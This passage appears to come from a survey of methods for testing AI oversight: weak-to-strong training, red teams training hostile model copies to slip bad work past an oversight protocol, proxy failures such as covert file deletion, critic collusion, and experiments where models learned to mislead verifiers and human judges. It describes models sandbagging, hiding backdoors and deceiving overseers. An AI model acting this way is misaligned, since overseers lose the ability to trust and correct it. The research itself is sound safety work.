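In the experiments by Le and colleagues, the unfamiliar data came later. Teacher and student learned from the same dataset of preferences, and the researchers then tested the student on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. A student can fall short on a new dataset because its labels were weak or because the lessons of one dataset don't carry over to another. Le and colleagues separated these two causes by adding a strong model trained on correct labels from the original dataset. For a student trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B,

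transfer part = (score of the strong model trained on correct labels from B) − (score of the strong model trained on correct labels from A)

weak-supervision part = (score of the strong model trained on correct labels from A) − (score of the student trained on weak labels from A),

with every score measured on B. The two parts add up to the student's full shortfall. In one of the harder cases, a Llama student learned from a dataset called HelpSteer3 and faced questions from another called Anthropic Helpful. It scored 54.4%. The strong model trained on correct labels from HelpSteer3 scored 61.0%, and the one trained on correct labels from Anthropic Helpful scored 72.6%.

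| | Transfer part | Weak-supervision part | Full shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, plain fine-tuning | 11.7 points | 6.6 points | 18.2 points |
| Average over all pairs, plain fine-tuning | 5.22 points | 1.15 points | 6.37 points |
| Average over all pairs, researchers' own method | 5.22 points | 0.23 points | 5.45 points |

The researchers' method, ANCHOR, penalises the student if its internal representation of a response drifts too far from the original model's. It removed most of the weak-supervision part but could not change the transfer part, which is by definition the same for every method.

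On average, more than four-fifths of the shortfall with plain fine-tuning would have occurred even if every label had been correct. Weak labels lowered performance by 1.15 points on unfamiliar datasets and 1.01 points on familiar ones, so they were not much more harmful on unfamiliar data. But the teachers in this study were not very weak. On the datasets they had learned from, the ceiling was never more than 5.3 points above the teacher, compared with almost 29 points for the weaker teacher on science questions in the study by Lang and colleagues. Weak labels could do much more harm if the teacher were further below the ceiling.

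Disagreement about the right answer may also account for some of the transfer part. The datasets differ in their questions, the length and style of the responses, and the rules for choosing the better response. Some of the preferences came from people and others from GPT-4. A model that has perfectly learned one group's idea of helpfulness will still lose points on a test based on another group's.

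### Rare failures and hidden knowledge

PGR uses average performance on questions with known answers, so a serious weakness may barely lower it. Suppose a student reviews 1,000 code changes, ten of which contain a backdoor. The teacher is right on 60% of the changes. The ceiling model is right on 80%, including all ten backdoors. If the student approves all ten backdoors but otherwise matches the ceiling model, it scores 79% and has a PGR of 0.95. An experimenter would have to score the backdoors separately to notice this failure.

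The formula also assumes that the ceiling model's score reflects its full ability. Suppose a strong model could score 95% but deliberately scores no more than 80%, even after training on correct labels. With a teacher at 60% and a student at 78%, PGR is 0.9, but the student has closed only 18 of the 35 points between the teacher's score and the strong model's true ability, or 51% of the gap. If the model holds back only when it learns from weak labels, PGR will be low, but the result will look like an ordinary failure to learn. Burns and colleagues did not set out to test whether weak supervision can draw out an ability that a model is hiding. Their plan for using the method on future systems assumes that a model trained only to predict text, or its future equivalent, will be capable but not deceptive.

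## Training a model to defeat its overseer as a test of the overseer

A model that behaved well only when its developers could check its work would score well on most of the measures so far. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a test that doesn't rely on the model's good behaviour. Developers take a copy of the model they plan to use and train it to do bad work that still earns good scores from their oversight protocol. If the training succeeds, the protocol can miss bad work. If it fails despite a serious effort, the developers have some evidence that the original model couldn't get bad work past the protocol either.

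The main example is a model that writes code for the datacentre it runs on. Such a model might be able to insert security flaws that reviewers can't spot.

### Local adequacy

Shlegeris and Greenblatt call an oversight process *locally adequate* if, for a particular model in a particular setting, it can recognise harmful actions that the model itself knows are harmful. A process that works when a model gives writing advice may fail when the same model writes code, or when next year's model replaces it. Developers would therefore run the test on the actual model they want to use, separately for each use. They would still have to extrapolate from test settings to the real one, but not from weaker models to stronger ones.

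The condition about the model's knowledge makes the standard easier to meet, because the overseer only has to keep up with what the model knows about the code, not know everything about it. It also means that a locally adequate process may miss honest mistakes, so developers need other measures, such as judge accuracy, for those.

Adversarial evaluation usually means looking for inputs that make a model fail, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. Shlegeris and Greenblatt call this *object-level* adversarial evaluation. In *meta-level adversarial evaluation*, experimenters look for models that make an oversight process fail.

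OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team that would automate the search for problematic behaviour in models and deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said in the podcast *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) that the aim was to detect such models, not to repair them. He also wanted to know how much effort it takes to produce a model that lies consistently enough to go undetected. Effort matters because a protocol that fails after an afternoon of training against it is weaker than one that fails after a month, even if the resulting models are equally bad.

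The test applies to the whole oversight process, including the people, their AI assistants and whatever they can find out about the results of the model's actions, but not to a reward model that developers train to predict the process's verdicts. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a model is more likely to exploit a helper system that directly supplies its training signal. Shlegeris and Greenblatt agree that reward models are hard to make robust, but worry less about this. If developers keep updating the reward model with fresh verdicts while the main model trains, any trick that the overseers can recognise should soon stop earning reward.

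Their argument works only if there is a better judge behind the reward model. In the training experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the AI judge was the final authority, so no one else could correct it with new verdicts. The judge was therefore the whole oversight process, and its failure was the kind that a meta-level test should reveal.

### The red team's objective

The *red team* trains the hostile copy, and the *blue team* designs the oversight protocol. In the simplest version of the test, the red team trains its copy with the reward

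R = αR_oversight − (1 − α)R_true.

R_oversight is the score the protocol gives the copy's work. R_true is the score the same work gets from a more reliable source, such as experts whose verdicts are withheld from the protocol. The minus sign means the copy gets more reward when R_true is lower. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the reward weighs a high R_oversight against a low R_true.

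When α = 1, the second term disappears and the copy trains only on the protocol's scores. This is ordinary training, and if the experts then measure the result, it is a sandwiching experiment. When α = 0, the copy is rewarded only for doing bad work, so it has no incentive to hide it. Values in between are more informative because they reward bad work that looks good.

Suppose a model could learn any of three policies, or ways of behaving. The normal policy gets 0.90 from the overseer and has a true quality of 0.85. A hostile policy gets 0.89 but has a true quality of only 0.40. Crude sabotage gets 0.30 and has a true quality of 0.10. The red team's reward for each policy is then:

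| α | Normal policy | Hostile policy | Crude sabotage | Policy that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.30 | Normal |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.22 | Hostile |
| 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.14 | −0.02 | Crude sabotage |

The hostile policy overtakes the normal one when α falls below about 0.98, because the copy can lower true quality by 0.45 while giving up only 0.01 of its oversight score. Each value of α produces a policy, and the red team can plot these policies as a trade-off curve with oversight score on one axis and true quality on the other. Under a good protocol, the copy has to give up a lot of oversight score to do a little more damage.

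### Comparing two protocols

Suppose a blue team is choosing between two protocols, and the overseer scores normal training at about 0.90 under either one. The red team looks for the worst policy that still scores 0.89.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality after normal training | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Worst true quality at an oversight score of 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| True quality lost for 0.01 of oversight score | 0.45 | 0.04 |

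A sandwiching experiment would favour Protocol A, because the normal model does slightly better work under it, but the adversarial test strongly favours Protocol B. If separate runs of normal training score anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92, a score of 0.89 would not look suspicious, so developers using Protocol A could have a model with a true quality of 0.40 and not know it. A protocol should be rated by the true quality of the worst policy that developers using it could not distinguish from a normal one, which is 0.40 for A and 0.78 for B.

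To apply this rule, experimenters have to decide what counts as normal. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggest that the hostile policy should score above the tenth percentile of normal training runs on average, and that it should take no single action that scores much worse than anything seen in normal training. The second condition is necessary because an average can hide a failure that the overseer caught. If 999 actions score 0.90 and one blatant act of sabotage scores zero, the average is still 0.8991. A stricter version of the test sets the threshold at the first percentile and bars the red team from using more training resources than the blue team did, which also addresses Leike's concern about effort.

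The threshold depends on how consistent normal training is. If every normal run scored between 0.895 and 0.905, a score of 0.89 would stand out, and neither hostile policy in the table would count as a pass. So the blue team can make the test harder for the red team by making training more predictable, even if the judges don't improve.

Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026), in *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, build this threshold into the definition:

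value of a protocol = lowest true score of any policy whose oversight score is within ε of the best possible.

The number ε represents slack in training or uncertainty in measuring the oversight score. The blue team chooses the protocol with the highest value. If the best possible score is 0.90 and ε is 0.015, the two protocols above have values of 0.40 and 0.78, as long as no worse policy scores between 0.885 and 0.89. Because any particular ε is hard to justify, Terekhov and colleagues also plot the whole curve. Under one scoring method, their red team found poor work that the weaker judge rated highly. The red team changed only the model's instructions, so a team that also trained the model might find something worse.

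Their definition also avoids a weakness of the α formula, which can miss policies where the trade-off curve bends inward. Suppose the normal policy again scores 0.90 with a true quality of 0.85, a second policy scores 0.89 with a true quality of 0.70, and a third scores 0.88 with a true quality of 0.10. No value of α makes the second policy the most rewarding. If 0.89 is the lowest passing score, a red team that relied on the formula would find only the normal policy and the third one, which scores too low to pass. It would report 0.85 as the lowest true quality that passes, when the correct answer is 0.70.

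Errors in R_true can distort the result in the other direction. The formula rewards the copy for anything the experts rate badly, including good work they misjudge. A very low R_true could then mean the copy has learned to exploit the experts' mistakes rather than the overseer's. Experimenters can guard against this by rechecking some of the work the experts rated worst, preferably with different experts.

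### Proxy failures

The formula needs a reliable R_true, but developers fear failures they can't detect. Shlegeris and Greenblatt's solution is to substitute a *proxy failure*, a bad behaviour that experimenters can verify by other means, for one they could not detect. They describe several ways to build proxy failures.

The simplest way to identify proxy failures is to check some of the work more carefully than the protocol does, as in the week-long reviews of sampled files described in the first section. A proxy failure is then any work that the protocol approves but the more careful check finds seriously flawed.

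Experimenters can also replace the harm with something easy to verify. In the datacentre example, the red team could train its copy to write code that looks safe but deletes a particular file on a server the model isn't supposed to reach. The experimenters then only have to check whether the file is gone. This approach works better for blatant harm than for advice that is merely less helpful than it could have been.

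The stand-in should also be harmless. Leike told Filan that he would not train a model to copy itself out of a company's computers, in case the model became good at doing so. He suggested goals such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a command that does nothing. He compared this to testing a building's security by hiring someone whose only task is to get inside and shake your hand.

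A third approach is to test the protocol on a different subject that the experimenters know more about. Suppose a company wants mathematicians to oversee a model's research in a new, poorly understood field. It could test the same protocol on number theory, using overseers who know as little about number theory as the real overseers know about the new field. Established number theorists would supply R_true. Unlike the non-experts in Bowman's experiment, these overseers are meant to be as well prepared for their task as the real overseers are for theirs.

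The model must not have too great an advantage in the substitute subject. It may have been trained on thousands of papers on number theory and almost none on the new field, which would make the test harder for the overseers than real use. Developers could train a model without any material on the substitute subject, but that would be expensive. Terekhov and colleagues took a cheaper precaution when they tested the oversight of research proposals. They used research questions from papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, and showed the papers only to the more reliable scorer.

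Backtesting applies the same idea to past events. To test the oversight of political forecasts for the next two months, experimenters can choose a similar situation from the past and hide later events from the overseers, but not from the people scoring the forecasts. However, the outcome may also be in the model's training data. A hostile copy could then use it to identify exactly which forecasts are wrong, which it couldn't do for future events, so the test may exaggerate the danger.

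In the last approach, the red team trains two copies of the model to earn good scores while giving answers that seriously contradict each other. Nobody needs to know the right answers, because if two approved copies give opposite answers to 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong on at least 40%. The experimenters then know that the protocol has approved a bad policy, even if they can't tell which one it is.

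Failing to produce such a pair is much weaker evidence. The overseers may be forcing every model to make the same mistake, as physicists who all believed in the aether might have done. Shlegeris and Greenblatt therefore want experimenters to also run tests where they know the right answers.

With any of these approaches, the experimenters have to imagine how a model might deceive them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think experimenters should be able to do this even for models somewhat more intelligent than people, because thinking of a deception is probably much easier than carrying it out, but they expect this to stop working eventually. They don't try to stop the model from realising that it is being tested, which would be much harder, although a model that realises this might deliberately underperform.

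### Whether the proxy matches the real failure

A proxy makes a valid test only if the model could get away with it exactly when it could get away with the real harm. Shlegeris and Greenblatt defend using file deletion as a proxy on these grounds. The model would have to gain the ability to run commands on the server before it could either delete the file or do real damage. If gaining that access is the hard part, the two tasks are about equally difficult.

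A red team's success shows that oversight is inadequate only if a model that can produce the proxy could also produce the real failure. This could be false in the datacentre, because deleting a file takes one command, while real sabotage might take many, each giving the reviewers another chance to notice something. The red team's success would then be a false alarm, and the blue team would waste money strengthening a protocol that was good enough.

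A proxy that is harder to get away with than the real failure is more dangerous, because the red team may then fail even though the protocol is inadequate. Suppose the hostile copy gains access without being caught in 10% of its attempts, and that real but subtle damage would then go unnoticed 90% of the time. The real failure would succeed in 9% of attempts. But if the overseers also read the server logs, and notice a missing file there 80% of the time, the proxy succeeds in only 2% of attempts. In 30 attempts, the red team would have a 55% chance of never succeeding with the proxy, compared with a 6% chance of never succeeding with the real failure.

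The experimenters could avoid this error by hiding the file's deletion from the overseers. More generally, they could use several proxies that share the difficult step but end differently. If the red team succeeds about equally often with all of them, the shared step probably determines the result. If its success rate varies widely, the endings matter, and the experimenters can't assume that the real failure would behave like any one of the proxies.

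Test results also depend on how experimenters count successes. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) warns that monitors, systems that flag harmful behaviour, may miss a different share of harmful examples in tests than in real use. One reason is that evaluators may select examples by whether the model completed the proxy task rather than by whether it behaved dangerously. Suppose a model makes 100 dangerous attempts and completes the proxy task in 40 of them. If the monitor misses four of the completed attempts and 26 of the others, its miss rate is 10% on the completed attempts but 30% on all the dangerous attempts.

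### Comparison with sandwiching

Sandwiching measures the quality of a model after normal training, while the adversarial test measures the worst quality that the protocol would allow. Shlegeris and Greenblatt see sandwiching's main advantage as its ability to measure improvements in a model's behaviour that don't come from a better overseer. For example, developers can make the model more inclined to be honest in the first place. An adversarial test doesn't measure these improvements because the red team trains the good behaviour away.

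In 2023, they knew of no method of this kind that seemed very useful. There is now at least one candidate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more documents about well-behaved AI to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter language models reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effect shrank after further training but did not disappear. A developer who relied only on adversarial tests might see no benefit from such a change.

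The adversarial test is useful when developers need to recognise every catastrophic action, because good average behaviour doesn't show that they can. Shlegeris and Greenblatt point out that many proposals for preventing sudden disasters start from a process that can tell whether any given action is catastrophic, even if it is too slow to run on every action. A sandwiching experiment might never test this ability. If a model takes a catastrophic action once in 10,000 tasks, an experiment with 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of including one.

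Sandwiching can also give the wrong answer if the protocol gives similar scores to several policies. *Unexploitable search* describes the same danger in tasks such as coding and research advice, where many solutions are acceptable and a misaligned model could exploit the choice between them. Under Protocol A, a model's work could have a true quality of 0.85 in subjects where it knows experts can check the answers, and 0.40 everywhere else. The overseer would give both about the same score. Sandwiching would measure 0.85, but the adversarial test would find the 0.40, because the red team directly trains its copy to do badly where experts can check.

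Some proxies are also useless in sandwiching. Normal training gives a model no incentive to delete the chosen file, so the file's survival would not show whether the overseers could have caught the deletion.

Leike raised two other problems with sandwiching in his interview with Filan. Experts are sometimes wrong, and non-experts may know too little to ask useful questions. In a preliminary experiment, people who couldn't code tried to find problems in code with an assistant's help and didn't know what to ask. The adversarial test has the first problem when it uses experts for R_true and the second when it uses inexperienced people as overseers.

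Shlegeris and Greenblatt recommend using both methods on dangerously powerful models. The example shows why neither result is enough to choose a protocol. Let *p* be the probability that the model is hostile and does the worst work it can get away with. The expected true quality is

Protocol A: 0.85 × (1 − *p*) + 0.40 × *p*

Protocol B: 0.82 × (1 − *p*) + 0.78 × *p*.

Protocol B is better if *p* is above about 7%. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate *p*, and average quality understates how bad a single catastrophe would be, so cautious developers might choose B even if they thought *p* was much lower.

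The adversarial test is harder to interpret when a protocol changes the model instead of only judging its work. If the blue team is given a hostile model and has to train it to be safe, it could pass by erasing everything the model had learned and training it again from scratch. That wouldn't help if the original training method produced hostile models. Any method that partly erases what the red team taught the model has a milder form of this problem, so a good result may show only that the red team's training was easy to undo.

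### When copies of the model help to oversee it

Many oversight protocols use AI assistants, which may be copies of the model under test, like the proposer and critic in the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran. A red team that trains only the proposer and keeps the critic honest would not test whether the two could collude, with the critic deliberately approving bad work.

Letting the red team choose the behaviour of every model in the protocol makes the test too easy. A critic that approves everything will let any flaw through, but normal training might never produce such a critic because it would earn low rewards. The red team therefore has to show that the models could collude without any of them doing noticeably worse at its own job.

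Shlegeris and Greenblatt tried to express this condition with an idea from game theory. A group of models is close to *equilibrium* if none of them could earn much more reward by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. Suppose a critic earns 0.5 for ignoring flaws but would earn 0.8 for reporting them. The group is then far from equilibrium, and training would probably push the critic towards honesty, so the red team can't count the group as a success. If the critic would earn only 0.51 for reporting flaws, training might leave the collusion in place, and the red team has found a real weakness.

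This definition is hard to apply to the way developers train models. If the proposer and the critic share weights, the critic can't change while the proposer stays the same, so it is unclear what equilibrium means. Even with separate weights, training one model against a fixed copy of another usually teaches it to exploit the other's specific weaknesses. In almost any group of models, including one that the blue team had trained normally, some model could therefore increase its reward by changing. A strict test for equilibrium would reject almost every group, while a loose one might accept critics that normal training would have corrected. Game theory also offers little guidance on what counts as an equilibrium when every player has limited computing power to look for a better strategy.

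Shlegeris and Greenblatt found a counterexample to every formal rule they tried, though they considered the counterexamples fairly unrealistic. They suggested using common sense to decide whether a red team has found a group of models that looks good to the overseer but behaves badly, and they knew of no case that would be hard to decide. Common sense may be good enough for a company looking for weaknesses in its own protocol. It is less satisfactory for comparing protocols, because two groups of experimenters could disagree about whether the same colluding models count as a failure.

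## What adversarial tests of oversight have found

Very few researchers have run the kind of test that Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed. The closest match is a 2025 experiment with a word game and simulated overseers. In 2024, an OpenAI team trained models to mislead a small AI verifier, and another study measured how well people judged models that had learned only to win approval. More recent work has left out parts of the test. Terekhov and colleagues' red team changed only a model's instructions, while Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained models against an AI judge without rewarding bad work. No published experiment seems to have trained a hostile model against human judges with AI help, although many proposals for scalable oversight rely on such judges.

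### A word game with simulated overseers

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment with a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a clue and another uses it to pick out the right words. A small language model, Llama 2 7B, learned to give the clues. The guesser was a fixed program that ranked ten words, six good and four bad, by how close they were in meaning to the clue, then guessed them in that order and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words guessed, which the researchers could calculate exactly.

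The overseers were also programs, so the researchers could choose their flaws. The *lazy* overseer ignored two of the good words and sometimes scored a clue too low. The *negligent* overseer ignored two of the bad words and sometimes scored a clue too high. The *biased* overseer considered every word but halved the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words, which also made scores too high. For example, if the clue is "ocean" and the guesser's ranking begins with wave, boat, shark, salt and island, of which only shark is bad, the true score is 2. A negligent overseer that ignores shark would count at least 4.

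The researchers compared three protocols:

- With no help, the overseer estimated the score by itself.
- In consultancy, the model listed the good words it expected the guesser to pick, and the overseer accepted or rejected the list. The model chose its own list, as in open consultancy.
- In critiques, a second model also claimed that some bad word would come before a listed one, and the overseer decided whether any such claim was right.

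Consultancy makes laziness harmless because the overseer has to check only the listed words. Critiques make negligence harmless too, because the overseer no longer has to search for bad words. Neither corrects bias. The researchers acknowledge that these results follow from how they wrote the programs, but the experiment could still measure how much damage an uncorrected flaw does and how large the drawbacks of the protection are.

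To make the model hostile, the researchers added an incentive to exploit the gap between the overseer's reward and the reward that a flawless overseer would have given. When the two agreed, the incentive had no effect. An earlier version lacked this property and harmed training even under a flawless overseer. The formula in the previous section lacks it too. If the overseer's score always equals the true score R, the red team's reward is

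αR − (1 − α)R = (2α − 1)R,

which shrinks to nothing as α falls to one half and then starts to reward bad work openly.

The researchers also replaced the language model with a simple search that drew random clues and kept one with the highest reward. The table gives the true scores for the trained model and for a search over eight clues, first without the incentive and then with an incentive of strength 0.75.

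| Protocol | Overseer | Trained model, no incentive | Trained model, incentive | Search, no incentive | Search, incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| No help | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.71 | 2.85 | 1.58 |
| No help | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.16 | 1.12 |
| No help | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 2.24 | 1.16 |
| Consultancy | Flawless or lazy | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
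| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| Critiques | Flawless, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 2.25 | 1.16 |

With a negligent overseer and no help, the incentive cut the trained model's true score by 38%, from 2.78 to 1.73. The overseer's own estimate fell by only 5%, from 4.22 to 4.00, so a developer watching that estimate would have noticed little. Ordinary training under the same overseer had already lowered the true score by 0.51 points compared with training under a flawless one, and the incentive lowered it by another 1.05. An experiment without the incentive would therefore have shown only about a third of the damage that the negligence made possible.

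A weaker incentive could also do harm. When the overseer had no help and ignored just one bad word, an incentive of strength 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's estimate by about 0.05.

Critiques protected a negligent overseer from both the trained model and the search. Consultancy appears to offer some protection against the model, whose true score fell by only 0.35, but the search did as much damage under consultancy as with no help. The model had probably not yet learned to exploit the flaw under consultancy, and the researchers suspect that longer training might have increased the effect. They still conclude that the model needs a stronger incentive to exploit the overseer under either consultancy or critiques. No protocol protected a biased overseer from the search.

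The lazy overseer shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. Without help, it scored 47% of the search's clues correctly when there was no incentive and 98% when there was. The incentive favoured clues that lacked the good features this overseer would have missed, so its low estimates became correct. But the clues became much worse, with their true score falling from 2.85 to 1.58.

Protection took a lot of computation. Under a flawless overseer, the model reached a true score of 2.7 in about 50 training steps with no help, 200 with consultancy and 300 with critiques. A step with critiques took about twice as much computation as one with consultancy, because it also trained a second model. If a step with no help took the same computation as one with consultancy, then reaching that score took about four times as much computation with consultancy as with no help, and about twelve times as much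 with critiques.

However, assistance reduced the overseer's work from an average of 9.0 comparisons per clue to 4.5 with consultancy and 2.3 with critiques. Consultancy saved no work over the whole of training because it ran for twice as many steps, but critiques halved the total. That tradeoff may be worthwhile where computation is plentiful and expert attention is scarce.

Critiques succeeded, but the incentive applied only to the model that gave the clues, so the experiment did not test for collusion with the critic. The critic's claims were also unusually easy to check, because the overseer could settle each one by comparing two words, whereas an objection to a piece of research might take days to refute.

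### Provers trained to mislead a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems and an overseer that learned from its mistakes. The overseer, or *verifier*, was a small model from the GPT-4 family that scored solutions written by a larger model, the *prover*. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role.

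In each round of training, the researchers first trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against that verifier. Each new verifier could therefore learn from solutions that earlier verifiers had scored wrongly.

The researchers measured a verifier's robustness by how many training steps an attacker needed to defeat it, which is close to the measure of effort that Leike wanted. For these tests, they trained separate provers that had only the sneaky role, so that sharing weights with a helpful prover could not slow the attack. For two of the three rewards they used, they counted the attack as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored the wrong ones as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third reward depended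 only on the verifier's score, and they counted the attack as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

Attackers generally needed more steps to defeat verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a thousandth, two of the three attacks continued to work until about the fifth round. Later verifiers were also better at picking the best solution from an equal mix of right and wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues caution that their attacks were far from exhaustive.

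A larger verifier did not always improve the training. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions became hard for people to follow. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, perhaps because such a weak model can't verify the solutions at all. Poorly chosen training settings may instead explain both failures.

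An adversarially trained verifier may also learn to recognise the attacker's style instead of finding errors. Under one reward, the helpful and sneaky provers wrote so differently that a tiny model could tell them apart. A verifier could then score their solutions correctly without checking the mathematics, but this would not help it against a new attacker with a different style. Attacks under that reward did not consistently take longer in later rounds. Under the reward that worked best, the two provers' styles became harder to distinguish over successive rounds.

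The researchers also tested whether training against a small model affected human readers. In their main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

The evidence about misleading solutions is much weaker. According to the paper's abstract, human accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell during training, but this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors that the researchers call potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the fall even if the solutions had not changed. Practice may also have affected the results, though it would more naturally have improved accuracy.

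For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. It solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible, and contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. This prover had no incentive to convince anyone, so a rise in human error after training is not enough to show that a model has learned to mislead, because its work may only have become harder to read.

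### Models trained for approval

The sneaky provers earned reward for being wrong, whereas Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether models would become more misleading if training rewarded only something like human approval. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. The tasks were questions about the QuALITY stories, reduced to two options, and programming problems from a collection called APPS.

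Human ratings at every training step would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For QuALITY, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of arguments for answers to such questions and another on general preferences between chatbot responses. For APPS, they designed a simple check to mimic how their evaluators tested programs. The check agreed with an evaluator almost as closely as two evaluators agreed with each other.

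After the model's training, 35 people judged its QuALITY answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged its APPS programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges did not know whether the model had produced an answer or program before or after training.

| | QuALITY, reward from verdicts on arguments | QuALITY, reward from general preferences | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
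| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in true correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

A developer who tracked approval would have reported progress on both tasks. In the first column, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The researchers calculated the false positive rate in the last row only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to a change in which questions it got wrong. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so lack of effort doesn't explain the rise either.

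As a check, the researchers trained other copies of the models on true correctness. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it did with the approval-like rewards. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the damage. The result differs from what Kirchner and colleagues found when they rewarded only right answers, perhaps because their prover trained for long enough to develop a strange style.

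### Whether ordinary training caused the damage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) criticized the QuALITY results after examining the code. They found that the training code gave the model only a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of each story, although the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

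When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then used a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. With the newer model and reasoning but only the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from access to the full story, but the newer model or the added reasoning also made a difference.

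For their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that the code also cut off roughly a third of the APPS problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on APPS. The APPS result is now the stronger evidence that training for approval can mislead people.

Members of the original team defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long source. The second argument is only partly convincing, because their own evaluators had three minutes with the story, while the reward model never saw it. The original paper also presented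 the experiment as ordinary training without mentioning either restriction.

The dispute is about how the models came to be misleading. Even with the stories in hand, the evaluators approved far more of the models' wrong answers after training. In a meta-level adversarial evaluation, that is enough to expose a weakness in the oversight, because a red team may use any training method that produces a model its overseers misjudge. The QuALITY results therefore remain good evidence that people with three minutes per answer are easy to mislead, but poor evidence that a competent developer would produce such a model by accident.

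Another result from Wen, Zhong and colleagues suggests that a red team's model may be a poor stand-in for a naturally misleading one. They tested a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on faulty programs from two models: one that others had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, and the APPS model trained for approval. Earlier work had found that probing could identify the first model's bad programs almost perfectly, but on the second model it did little better than guessing. The second model may not have represented its mistakes as mistakes, in which case local adequacy doesn't cover them. A protocol that relies on such probes could pass a test against a deliberately hostile copy and still miss errors that ordinary training has made more convincing.

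## When a failed attack is evidence that oversight works

Suppose the red team trains its hostile copy for a month, and the protocol catches all of the copy's bad work. The blue team would like to conclude that the protocol is adequate for this model. That conclusion follows from two premises:

1. The red team did not find a policy that does bad work and still earns a normal score from the protocol.
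2. If this model could have followed such a policy, the red team would have found it.

The experimenters can observe the first directly, as long as their measure of true quality is sound. The second is an assumption about the red team's ability, and the value of a failed attack depends heavily on it. Suppose the developers thought before the test that there was a 50% chance that such a policy existed. If the red team finds existing policies 85% of the time, its failure lowers that probability to

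(0.5 × 0.15) / (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5) ≈ 13%.

If the red team finds them only 30% of the time, its failure lowers the probability only to 41%.

### Too little search

Research on image classifiers shows how easily people mistake the failure of a weak attack for evidence of a strong defence. An *adversarial example* is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, but only a handful have held up. Weak attacks had often missed adversarial examples, so vulnerable classifiers looked robust.

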